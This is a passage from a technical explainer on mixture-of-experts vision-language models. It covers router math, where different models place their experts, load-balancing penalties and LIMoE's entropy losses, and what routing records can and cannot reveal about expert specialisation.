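# Mixture-of-experts vision-language models and what their routing reveals

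## What are mixture-of-experts layers and vision-language models?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Many of the larger ones contain mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers. An ordinary layer passes every piece of input through the same block of parameters. An MoE layer has several such blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each piece. This lets a model store far more parameters than it uses for any one piece of input. It also produces a record of which experts processed each piece. Some researchers use this record to identify specialised experts, but others find that routing patterns explain little about how a model arrives at its output.

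### How a transformer handles words and image patches

Most recent vision-language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) proposed for machine translation. A transformer operates on a sequence of units called tokens, each represented by a vector. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. It then adds information about position, because the arithmetic that follows would otherwise ignore word order.

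Images need little extra machinery. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, flattens each patch into a list of numbers, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of the standard length. The number of patches is N = HW/P², so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens, each of which starts out as 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). After that step, patches and words are both vectors with positions, and a model can put them in one sequence.

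Each transformer layer then performs two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token, including its own, scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The token's update is the weighted sum of the values. This way, a pronoun's token can receive information from the noun it refers to, and an image patch can receive information from the patches around it or from a question about the picture.

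The feed-forward network (FFN) comes next, and it works on each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, x has 512 entries. The first matrix expands it to 2,048, the max operation sets negative entries to zero, and the second matrix reduces the result back to 512. The attention and feed-forward steps both have residual connections, so the layer adds each step's output to its input instead of replacing the input. A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given layer. By the middle of the network, attention has already mixed information from other tokens into a patch's hidden state, so a map of where each patch was routed may reflect more than that patch's pixels.

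Experts replace the feed-forward networks, which hold most of the parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count about 4d² parameters per layer in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward network, where d is the vector length. They propose that the network's first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second stores what to output when a pattern occurs. To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 pattern detectors in a 16-layer language model, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns that recurred in them. The students found at least one for every detector, such as phrases that end in a time range or passages about television shows.

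They also found an average of 3.6 patterns per detector. A typical input activates hundreds of detectors per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. So a feed-forward network is partly readable before anyone divides it into experts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the same components with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to break hidden states into readable features, and finds little difference in interpretability. To aid understanding, experts have to be easier to interpret than the undivided network.

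### Contrastive, masked-prediction and generative models

A contrastive model encodes images and text separately as vectors, usually with one network for each. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). A user can classify a photograph without further training by writing the candidate labels as text and choosing the label whose vector is closest to the photograph's. The output is a similarity score, which suits retrieval. Shen, Yao and colleagues point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2023) that these models have more trouble with tasks like visual reasoning.

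Masked-prediction models learn by predicting hidden parts of their input. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on text alone, on images alone and on image-text pairs. They masked 15% of the tokens in plain text and 40% of the patches in images. For each masked patch, the model predicted a discrete code from a separate image tokenizer rather than the raw pixels. In image-text pairs, they masked 50% of the text, so that the remaining words often aren't enough to determine the missing ones and the image helps the model predict them. FLAVA is also a masked-prediction model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as its example of the method. The literature uses terminology loosely. Shen and colleagues, for example, call their objective "generative" because the model reconstructs its input.

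In this section, a generative model is one that writes text, token by token, in response to images and text. Such a model usually combines a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model with a shallow adaptor that maps image tokens into the space of the language tokens, as *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) describes. LLaVA and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL both have this form. Qwen3-VL's adaptor also compresses neighbouring visual features before the language model processes them together with the text, according to *CoMa* (2026). One image token inside such a language model can therefore represent several patches that a vision encoder has already processed. The types of vision-language model overlap in practice, and *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) stresses that many models mix the training objectives.

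### The mixture-of-experts layer

Take a transformer layer and replace its feed-forward network with E feed-forward networks of the same shape and different weights. Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, write the output for a token with hidden state x as

MoE(x) = Σ g(x)ᵢ eᵢ(x)

where eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and g(x)ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The router is one learned matrix W. It computes a score for each expert, Wx, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and sets all but the k largest to zero:

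g(x) = TOPₖ(softmax(Wx))

An expert with weight zero contributes nothing to the sum, so the computer skips it. That is the entire saving.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router's scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0.

| Expert | Score | Probability after softmax | Weight after the top-2 cut | Weight after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
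| 2 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With renormalised weights, the layer outputs 0.73 times the first expert's vector plus 0.27 times the second's. Not all models use renormalised weights. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, select the top k scores before the softmax, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 directly. Riquelme and colleagues select them after the softmax and keep 0.64 and 0.23. The choice matters when k is 1, because a single renormalised weight always equals 1, so training cannot adjust the router through it. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, send each token to one expert and therefore keep the raw probability as that expert's weight.

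The simplest routing log lists only the selected experts, so here it would not show that the weights of experts 1 and 2 differ by a factor of nearly three.

The router computes each expert's score as the dot product of the token's hidden state with one row of W. Each expert therefore has a fixed direction in the space of hidden states, and a token goes to the experts whose directions best match its hidden state. The router has no direct access to the word or image patch, or to what the experts would do with it.

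### Stored parameters, active parameters and dropped tokens

These models have a total parameter count, which covers everything the model stores, and an active parameter count, which covers only the parameters it uses for one token. The two counts are equal in a dense model, which has no expert selection. *Theia* (2026), a study that captioned 100,000 images with two Qwen3.5 models, gives a current vision-language example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This model stores 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, with 9 of 256 experts active.

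The share of parameters active for each token is larger than the ratio of selected experts suggests, because attention and other non-expert layers run for every token. The text model Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts per layer, or 6.25%, but *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active, nearly 11%. These figures imply roughly 29 billion parameters in the experts and 1.5 billion elsewhere. Using only some experts reduces computation, but all 30.5 billion parameters must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them.

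Some models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *DeepSeekMoE* while addressing two problems they saw in layers with few, large experts. The first is that several experts learn the same common knowledge, because tokens of all kinds need it. Shared experts are meant to store that knowledge instead. The second is that very different tokens go to the same expert, which must then store unrelated knowledge. To reduce this, Dai and colleagues split each expert into smaller ones and select proportionally more of them. The computation stays constant, but many more combinations are possible: selecting 2 of 16 experts allows 120, and selecting 8 of 64 allows 4,426,165,368.

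Both changes affect what a routing record can reveal. The router does not choose the shared experts, so the record contains nothing about what they compute. With billions of possible combinations, if the computation depends on which experts act together, labeling each expert separately may also miss the combinations that matter.

In training, each expert often has a fixed capacity, the maximum number of tokens it can process from one batch. Fedus and colleagues set a capacity because the chips they used require array sizes fixed in advance. They divide the number of tokens in the batch by the number of experts and multiply by a capacity factor, usually a little above 1 to leave some slack. When each token goes to k experts, the capacity rises by a factor of k. Eight images of 196 patches each, with k = 2 and 32 experts, produce 3,136 assignments, or 98 per expert if the router spreads them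 evenly. With the capacity factor of 1.05 that Riquelme and colleagues use in training, each expert accepts at most 103.

If an expert is already at capacity, any further token routed to it is dropped, meaning that the expert doesn't process it. The residual connection carries the token's hidden state to the next layer, unchanged unless the token's other selected expert processes it. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped, but a record of the router's choices during training can still list a token under an expert that never processed it.

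Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, because the experts that receive more tokens improve faster and the router then selects them even more. This leaves the other experts' parameters underused, and the overloaded experts slow down the hardware, so developers add load balancing, usually as an extra penalty in training.

### Where the idea came from

The mixture of experts predates the transformer by a quarter of a century. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a set of small networks alongside a gating network, the forerunner of today's router, so that learning one subtask would not overwrite another. They tested the system on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, using two frequency measurements for each sound. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, and each expert could draw only a straight boundary,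 so no single expert could handle all four vowels.

In the run that Jacobs and colleagues describe in detail, one expert learned to separate the first pair of vowels and two others shared the second pair, where the best boundary is slightly curved. The remaining experts fell out of use. In every run with four or eight experts, only two or three stayed active. The system classified 90% of the test sounds correctly, the same as an ordinary network, but trained in about half the time.

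It was also easier to read than most neural networks, because with two input measurements and straight boundaries, the whole division of labour fits on one chart. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton also reported that such systems could uncover "interesting decompositions" of a harder vowel task. The kind of decomposition depended strongly on the input to the gating network, an early sign that a division of labour may reflect the information given to the router as much as the structure of the problem.

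The 1991 training objective also encouraged experts to specialise in a way that the modern one does not. Jacobs and colleagues scored each expert on producing the whole answer by itself. They rejected scoring the weighted sum of all the experts' outputs because that trains each expert to correct the error left by the others, so many experts end up working on every case. Modern layers use the weighted sum again, and the top-k cut keeps the number of experts per token small. Nothing in the training objective requires one expert's output to make sense without the others in the sum.

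The modern mixture-of-experts layer dates from 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues placed up to 131,072 experts between the layers of a recurrent language model, an older design than the transformer. They wanted to increase the model's capacity with little extra computation. They also reported that the experts became "highly specialized" by syntax and meaning. For three of the 2,048 experts in a translation model, they ranked the inputs in a training batch by router weight and listed the words around the top ones. One expert's list is full of references to research and innovation, and another's has words for speed. The third expert received the article "a" in phrases like "plays a central" and "taken a leading".

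The table is appealing, but it is weak evidence because it covers only three experts, chosen by the researchers, and only the inputs with the highest weights. Researchers still hope to interpret what experts do, and Shen and colleagues list interpretability among the things they built their vision-language model to study.

### Four tests of what routing explains

"Specialisation" can mean that an expert receives one kind of input, or that it computes something particular to that input. Researchers usually measure the former by comparing expert usage across types of text, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note. They argue that the resulting patterns often defy human interpretation. Four questions keep the claims apart:

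- Selectivity: do certain inputs go to certain experts? The baseline is the uniform rate, k divided by E, which is the share of tokens an expert would get if the router had no preferences. For 8 experts out of 128 that is 6.25%, and an expert that receives 30% of all image tokens is clearly selective for them.
- Description: can a stated rule predict routing on new inputs? Anyone can find a theme in a list of twenty examples. A rule such as "this expert gets words for speed" has to name in advance which unseen tokens will go there and which will not.
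- Content: does routing match what the expert computes? An expert might receive mostly animal pictures and do something to them that has nothing to do with animals, such as adjusting for brightness. It might also be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, as the mixed experts that worried Dai and colleagues would be.
- Dependence: does the output need that expert? The direct check is a lesion, the removal of one or more experts from a trained model, followed by a measurement of what performance is lost. If several experts have learned the same common knowledge, removing a highly selective one may cost very little.

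## Where do the experts sit in a vision-language model?

A routing record covers only the layers that contain experts and the tokens that reach those layers, so what we can learn from it depends on where developers put the experts. They have tried the layers of a transformer that handles both images and text, the vision encoder, the connector between the encoder and the language model, and the language model, which is now the usual place. Following two tokens through each design shows how the designs differ. Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog with the question "Is the dog asleep?" The image token comes from a patch on the dog's ear, and the text token is the word "dog".

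### Fixed routing by modality

The simplest design has experts but no learned router. In *VLMo* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), each transformer layer has one attention step for all tokens and a small set of feed-forward networks: one for images, one for text and, in the top layers, one for both. A fixed rule picks the network based on the token's modality and the layer's position. In the first 10 of VLMo-Base's 12 layers, the ear patch goes through the vision network and the word "dog" through the language network. In each of the last two layers, both go through that layer's fusion network. VLMo-Large has 24 layers and uses fusion networks in the top three.

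If the photograph is given without any text, its patches go through the vision networks in every layer, and the model produces one vector for the whole image. VLMo can therefore use the same weights for retrieval and for answering questions about a picture. For retrieval, it encodes images and captions separately, so a search system can compute the image vectors once and store them. For questions, it processes image and text as one sequence, and attention can carry information between the ear patch and the word "dog" in every layer. Using this joint mode for retrieval would take a separate pass for every possible image-caption pair.

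Bao and colleagues first trained attention and the vision networks on images alone. They then froze both and trained the language networks on text, so the language networks had to learn to work with attention weights fitted to images. Finally, they trained everything on image-text pairs.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) enlarged the design to 40 layers in *Image as a Foreign Language* and called the model BEiT-3. Each of its feed-forward networks has about 17.3 million parameters. The 40 vision networks and the 40 language networks have 692 million parameters each in total, and the three fusion networks at the top have 52 million combined. The shared attention steps have only 317 million. When BEiT-3 encodes an image by itself, it uses about 1 billion of its 1.9 billion parameters.

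In VLMo and BEiT-3, a token's modality, its layer and whether it has a paired input fully determine which expert processes it, so the routing can be known without running the models. The experts are perfectly selective by design, so the routing is no evidence about what the vision and language networks compute differently.

### One pool for both modalities, or one for each

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022) dropped the fixed rule in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*. Their model, LIMoE, uses a separate linear layer for each modality to turn patches and words into vectors of the same length. All tokens then pass through the same transformer, and the router in each expert layer assigns them to experts in one shared pool without using a modality label. The largest version, LIMoE-H/14, has 32 layers, 12 of which contain 32 experts each, with k = 1. It stores 5.6 billion parameters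 and applies 675 million to each token.

In LIMoE, the router could send the ear patch and the word "dog" to the same expert in all twelve layers, or in none. If they separate, the router has learned to separate them, which can't be concluded from VLMo's routing. LIMoE's routing is also unusually easy to interpret because it is a contrastive model that encodes the photograph and its caption separately. Attention never mixes them, so the ear patch's routing reflects the picture alone. The division of labour isn't entirely spontaneous, though, because Mustafa and colleagues trained LIMoE with balancing penalties that act on image and text tokens separately.

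Shen and colleagues combined the fixed split with learned routing. The base version of their model, VL-MoE, has 12 layers and follows the VLMo layout, except that in every second layer a pool of 32 experts replaces the vision network and another pool of 32 replaces the language network. Each pool has its own router, with k = 1. The fixed rule sends the ear patch to the image pool and the word "dog" to the text pool, and each pool's router then picks one expert for its token. From layer 10 onwards, both tokens go through dense fusion networks. VL-MoE has 2 billion parameters and uses 180 million per token.

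Shen and colleagues left the fusion networks dense to avoid instability. Fusion experts would receive image and text tokens together, as LIMoE's experts do, and image tokens usually outnumber text tokens, by 3 to 17 times in the LIMoE experiments. Mustafa and colleagues had found that standard balancing methods can fail under these conditions, spreading the image tokens across experts but sending the text tokens to one expert that has no capacity left for them. Separate pools of experts for each modality keep image and text tokens from competing for the same capacity.

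VL-MoE's advantage over a comparable dense model was smaller when it predicted masked parts of image-text pairs than when it worked on images or text alone. Shen and colleagues suspected that this was because the fusion networks had not been expanded into experts, a step they left to future work.

VL-MoE learns how to route tokens within each pool of experts, so a researcher can check whether patches of animals go to the same expert. The routing record can't show whether an image of a dog and the word "dog" share an expert, because no expert receives both image and text tokens. For an image-text pair, the record also ends before layer 10, where image and text tokens first go through the same feed-forward network.

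### Experts in the vision encoder

In 2021, Riquelme and colleagues put experts into a Vision Transformer. Their model, V-MoE, classified images and had no text side. Later work added experts to contrastive models, whose image halves serve as vision encoders for many generative models. In the most recent example, *MoE-ViE*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues at Meta (2026) added experts to the image half and left the text half unchanged, because a generative model built on top would use only the image half.

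MoE-ViE has 32 experts in each expert layer, including one shared expert, each a quarter as wide as the feed-forward network that they replace together. The two smaller models activate four experts for each token, which need about as much arithmetic as the original network, and the largest model activates eight. Using narrow experts seems to improve accuracy. In a small test model with total expert capacity held fixed, accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark rose from 70.6% with full-width experts to 72.9% with quarter-width ones, and even narrower experts brought no further gain. The first block of the encoder stays dense because Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from experts there, which they attribute to the general, low-level features that the block extracts.

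The router also scores experts with a sigmoid function rather than the softmax described earlier. Under softmax, raising one expert's probability lowers all the others, whereas the sigmoid maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently. Experts therefore don't compete until the router selects the top k, after which it rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to one.

In a vision-language model with this encoder, the ear patch passes through the dense first block and then, in every later block, through the shared expert and a few routed ones. The encoder never receives the user's question, so it routes the photograph the same way whether the user asks about the dog, the sofa or the weather outside. Each token starts as one patch, so the routing can be drawn as a map over the picture, as Zhang and colleagues do. Such a map can show how the encoder divides up an image, but not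 which parts the language model later used for its answer.

### Experts in the connector

CuMo has experts in its vision encoder and in its connector, the adaptor between the vision encoder and the language model. Its developers made these experts by upcycling, which Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*, describe as copying a trained feed-forward network several times and adding a new router. One version of CuMo uses Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that also has experts, and another uses Mistral-7B, a dense model, which has none.

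In *MoCHA*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put experts only in the connector. They argue that visual features suit specialised experts because they mix objects, scenes, attributes and spatial relationships, while the output of language models is uniform enough not to need them. MoCHA runs every image through four different vision encoders. Each encoder has its own connector with four experts and k = 2, and each expert is a two-layer network.

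The dog's ear therefore reaches the connectors as several tokens, at least one from each encoder, and two experts process each token. MoCHA puts the resulting tokens in one sequence and blends each with similar tokens, up to three from the same encoder and seven from the others. A dense language model then processes the blended sequence together with the word "dog", which doesn't go through the connectors.

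This placement gives the least routing data. Each image token has a single routing decision, which selects one of six possible pairs of experts. Under uniform routing, each expert would receive 50% of the tokens, so even an expert that received every token would be at only twice the uniform rate. The four pools are unrelated, so expert 1 behind one encoder has nothing in common with expert 1 behind another. Because the blending comes after the experts, a researcher also can't follow one expert's output into the language model as a separate token.

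### Experts in the language decoder

Unlike MoCHA, most vision-language models from large developers have their experts in the language model. An early example, MoE-LLaVA, started from a dense model that had already learned to connect images with language, and upcycled its feed-forward networks into experts. Upcycled experts start out identical, and Zheng and colleagues warn that they may remain functionally similar after training. If they do, a router can sort tokens sharply among experts that do nearly the same thing.

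DeepSeek-VL2 instead used a separate vision encoder followed by a language model with both shared and routed experts. Zheng and colleagues list Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and InternVL3.5 among the models that use this general arrangement. Others, such as Qwen3.5 and Llama 4, combine text and vision earlier in training. ERNIE 5.0 has a single pool of experts trained on text, images, video and audio, with routing that does not depend on modality.

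The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives enough detail to trace the ear patch through the whole model. A dense vision encoder first processes the patch together with the rest of the photograph. A two-layer connector then merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring features into one image token, so the ear patch shares a token with its neighbours. This token enters the language model in the same sequence as the word "dog", whose vector comes from an ordinary embedding lookup. In every layer, attention runs first, and then one router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, whatever its modality.

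Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes them through separate connectors, and adds them to the image tokens' hidden states in the first three layers of the language model. If the ear token changes experts early on, the cause may be this added visual input rather than the language model's own computation.

The experts in Qwen3-VL come from language models that, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text before they processed any image. The first stage of vision-language training updated only the connector, so the first image tokens went through routers and experts fitted entirely to text. The Qwen team then trained all the parts together on roughly 2 trillion tokens of mixed data. Any expert that now favours images either did so by chance from the outset or came to do so during these later stages.

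In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL and Google's Gemma 4. The table gives the configurations of these models and of the largest Qwen3-VL, whose figures come from the Qwen3 report.

| Model | Expert layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Uniform rate | Shared experts | Balancing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | none | training penalty |
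| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 94 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | none | training penalty |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 26, after one dense layer | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 | learned bias for each expert |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | a dense network in parallel | – |

Load balancing usually relies on a penalty during training. Kimi-VL has a learned bias, a number it adds to an expert's score when selecting experts, and it still applies this bias after training. An expert can therefore receive a token partly because of its bias, and a list of selected experts doesn't show whether that happened or the expert was a good match.

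The models also differ in their shared parts, which process every token. In Qwen3-VL, every feed-forward computation in the language model appears in the routing record. In Kimi-VL, two of the eight experts that process a token are shared, so the record omits them. Gemma 4 sends each token through a dense network alongside its eight selected experts. Two models with identical routing records could therefore differ greatly in how much of the feed-forward computation their routed experts do.

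Maps of image routing also differ in sharpness. Most of the larger Gemma 4 models use a 550-million-parameter vision encoder with 16-pixel patches, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists maximum token counts from 70 to 1,120 per image. Ge and colleagues ran Gemma 4 with up to 280 tokens per image and Qwen3-VL with up to 1,280. On a large photograph, one Gemma token can therefore cover several times the area of a Qwen token, and researchers may be unable to identify an expert for ears because no token is small enough to contain only an ear.

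Experts in the decoder produce the most complete routing record, since the same pool handles the image, the question and every word of the answer. This record is also the easiest to misread. In the image-question pairs that Ge and colleagues ran through Qwen3-VL, image tokens outnumber text tokens 18 to 1, so an expert with no preference would get only about 5% of its tokens from text. By raw counts, 60% of all experts get less than 5% of their tokens from text and look like vision experts. Ge and colleagues correct for the imbalance by comparing the share of all image selections that go to an expert with the share of all text selections that do. After the correction, only 16% of the experts fall below the 5% line.

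The order of the input also affects routing. A standard language decoder lets each token attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. If the photograph comes before "Is the dog asleep?", the question cannot affect the routing of the ear token, although the picture can affect the routing of the word "dog". A researcher who wants to know whether a question changes how a decoder routes an image has to put the question first. In VLMo's joint mode, information flows in both directions.

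### Designs that mix modality-specific and shared experts

When all tokens share one pool of experts, training determines how the experts divide between image and text, whereas separate pools fix that division in advance. *MoIIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two designs inside the language decoder. Its main configuration has four experts per layer: one for image tokens, one for text tokens and two for both. An image router selects the top k experts for each image token from the image expert and the two shared ones, and a text router does the same for each text token, using the text expert and the shared ones. A token may go only to its own modality's expert, only to shared experts, or to a combination. All four experts start as copies of the same feed-forward network from a dense language model.

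Wang and colleagues designed MoIIE this way because strictly separate pools might miss links between modalities, such as the link between the word "dog" and the part of the picture that shows the dog. They compared MoIIE with a fully shared pool and with fully separate ones under the same training, and MoIIE scored 0.5 to 1.2 points higher on average across a range of benchmarks. The margin is small, and the wider evidence is mixed. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Shukor and colleagues in which experts that developed modality preferences on their own outperformed experts with assigned modalities.

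The explanation in terms of cross-modal links is also weaker than it sounds, because a feed-forward expert processes one token at a time. Attention connects the ear token to the word "dog". A shared expert can only apply the same transformation to both tokens, which may well be useful but isn't an interaction between them.

MoIIE's routing record shows how often tokens of each modality choose a shared expert over their own, which the other designs' records cannot show. The baseline for this rate is two thirds, because two of the three experts available to any token are shared and routers with no preference would choose all three equally often. The two routers have separate weights, and nothing in the design requires their directions for a shared expert to match, so the ear token and the word "dog" can reach the same shared expert for unrelated reasons.

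## How is routing kept balanced between images and text?

Router collapse is the tendency to send most tokens to a few experts. The standard remedies count tokens without distinguishing text from images. This works in a model that handles only one of the two, but in a vision-language model the totals can look even while the experts process almost none of the text.

### Standard balancing methods

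A balancing penalty, also called an auxiliary loss, grows as the experts' shares of the work become less even. Riquelme and colleagues used two such penalties in V-MoE, both adapted from Shazeer and colleagues' 2017 model. The importance loss adds up the probability that the router gives each expert over all tokens in a batch, then measures how much these totals vary:

importanceᵢ = Σₓ softmax(Wx)ᵢ

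importance loss = (standard deviation of importance ÷ mean of importance)²

The loss is zero when all experts have the same total, but they can still receive different numbers of tokens. For example, with three experts and k = 1, the router might give the experts probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07 for half of the tokens, and 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60 for the other half. The totals are almost equal, but expert 2 never receives a token.

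The load loss therefore balances the number of assignments. Training can't use the counts directly, because they change in whole steps and have no useful gradient. V-MoE's router adds a little random noise to its scores, so Riquelme and colleagues instead computed the probability that an expert would still reach the top k if its noise were drawn again:

loadᵢ = Σₓ P((Wx)ᵢ + new noise ≥ k-th highest score)

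The load loss is the same squared ratio, applied to these sums. V-MoE uses the average of the two losses, multiplied by 0.01.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer's Switch Transformer has a single, simpler penalty, which many later models adopted:

L = α E Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of assignments that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the penalty's strength. If both fᵢ and Pᵢ are uniform, the sum times E equals 1. If one of four experts receives every token, with an average probability of 0.7, it equals 2.8. Only Pᵢ has a gradient, so training lowers the probabilities of the experts with the most tokens. A larger α makes usage more even, but it can harm performance on the main task when balancing conflicts with specialisation, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes.

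To avoid this conflict, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the penalty with a bias bᵢ for each expert. The router selects the experts with the k highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's ordinary score. After each batch, the training program compares the expert's token count cᵢ with the average count c̄ and moves the bias by a small step u:

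bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Suppose k is 2 and three experts have scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52 for some token. Expert 2 has been receiving more than its share of tokens and has a bias of −0.02, while expert 3 has a bias of +0.02. The biased scores are 0.60, 0.53 and 0.54, so the token goes to experts 1 and 3, even though expert 2 matches it better than expert 3. The bias affects only the selection, so the weight of expert 3's output still depends on its original score of 0.52.

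Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek compared the two methods in language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the penalty, the busiest expert's load exceeded the average by 72% in the smaller model and 52% in the larger one. With the bias, the excess was 4% in both. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only slightly better with the bias, falling from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one. DeepSeek-V3 also uses the bias, according to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026).

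### How a balanced router can drop all the text

A small example shows how these penalties let LIMoE's router crowd the text tokens onto one full expert. In one of Mustafa and colleagues' standard setups, each image has 196 tokens and each caption has 16. A batch of 32 image-caption pairs would therefore contain 6,272 image tokens and 512 text tokens. With 32 experts, k = 1 and V-MoE's capacity factor of 1.05, an even share would be 212 tokens per expert, and each expert would accept at most 223.

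Now suppose the router spreads the image tokens evenly, 196 to each expert, but sends all the text to expert 1. If the image tokens come first in the batch, expert 1 has room for 27 text tokens and drops the other 485. The table shows the importance loss for this and three other cases, assuming the router gives each token's chosen expert a probability close to 1.

| Routing | Tokens sent to expert 1 | Text tokens processed | Importance loss |
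|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text both spread evenly | 212 | 512 | 0 |
| Images spread evenly, all text to expert 1 | 708 | 27 | 0.18 |
| The same, with 27 more image tokens to expert 1 | 735 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Everything to expert 1 | 6,784 | 0 | 31 |

The balancing loss barely penalizes sending all the text to one expert when text is a small share of the tokens. If image tokens are spread evenly across the E experts, the loss is (E − 1)t², where t is the text's share of all tokens. This is 6% of the maximum penalty when image tokens outnumber text tokens 3 to 1, and 0.3% when the ratio is 17 to 1. These ratios are the two ends of the range in the LIMoE experiments.

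LIMoE's router could behave as in the example, coming within 0.5% of the minimum importance loss by balancing the image tokens perfectly and dropping every text token. Models with this problem trained unstably and performed poorly.

### LIMoE's entropy losses

To prevent this, Mustafa and colleagues added penalties that they computed separately for each modality. Both use entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one expert has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log E, when all experts are equally likely. For the tokens x of one modality,

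local loss = average over x of H(p(expert | x))

global loss = −H(average over x of p(expert | x))

The local loss pushes the router to choose one expert clearly for each token. The global loss pushes it to use many experts across all tokens of the same modality. With the classic penalties alone, some experts came to favour text, but the router kept changing which ones, and experts dropped many text tokens. Adding the local loss for text stopped the changes but sent all text tokens to a single expert. Routing became stable, with few tokens dropped, only when the global loss was added too.

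Text needs several experts but not all 32, so Mustafa and colleagues put a threshold on the global loss:

max(0, log S − H(average over x of p(expert | x)))

An even spread over S experts has an entropy of log S, so the penalty disappears once a modality uses S experts evenly or a larger number unevenly. S is therefore a soft minimum on the number of experts each modality uses. For text, S was 9 in most of the smaller test models and 4 in LIMoE-H/14.

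Without the threshold, the sum of the local and global losses is the negative of the mutual information between tokens and experts within a modality. Mutual information measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about its expert. If half of the text tokens always go to expert A and the other half to expert B, the mutual information is log 2. If all tokens go to A, or if the router gives every expert the same probability for every token, it is zero. Minimising both losses thus trains the router to send different tokens to different experts, regardless of how it sorts them.

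Mustafa and colleagues tried combinations of two to five penalties from a set of seven and compared the best model that used each penalty with the best that did not. When the local entropy loss was applied to text, the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 53.3% to 56.2%. The global entropy loss on text raised it from 54.3% to 56.2%. For images, the global loss made little difference because image tokens already used many experts, and the local loss lowered the best accuracy from 56.2% to 53.5%.

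The imbalance between modalities does not fully explain the advantage of the entropy losses. Mustafa and colleagues varied the number of image tokens by changing the patch size, while keeping 16 text tokens per caption. With 16 image tokens, a 1:1 ratio, accuracy was 40.7% with the entropy losses and 26.8% with the classic penalties. With 196 image tokens, it was 57.2% and 17.5%. With 324, the gap narrowed to 58.1% against 40.8%, so the benefit does not simply grow with the imbalance. These figures come from single runs of an unstable method, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the entropy losses gave higher accuracy at every ratio.

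A fixed division of the experts worked about as well as a shared pool. When Mustafa and colleagues reserved 5 experts for text and 27 for images, the model reached 56.8% without any entropy losses, compared with 56.9% for the shared pool. They kept the shared pool because fixed divisions are harder to extend to many modalities and tasks.

### Which tokens an overfull expert drops

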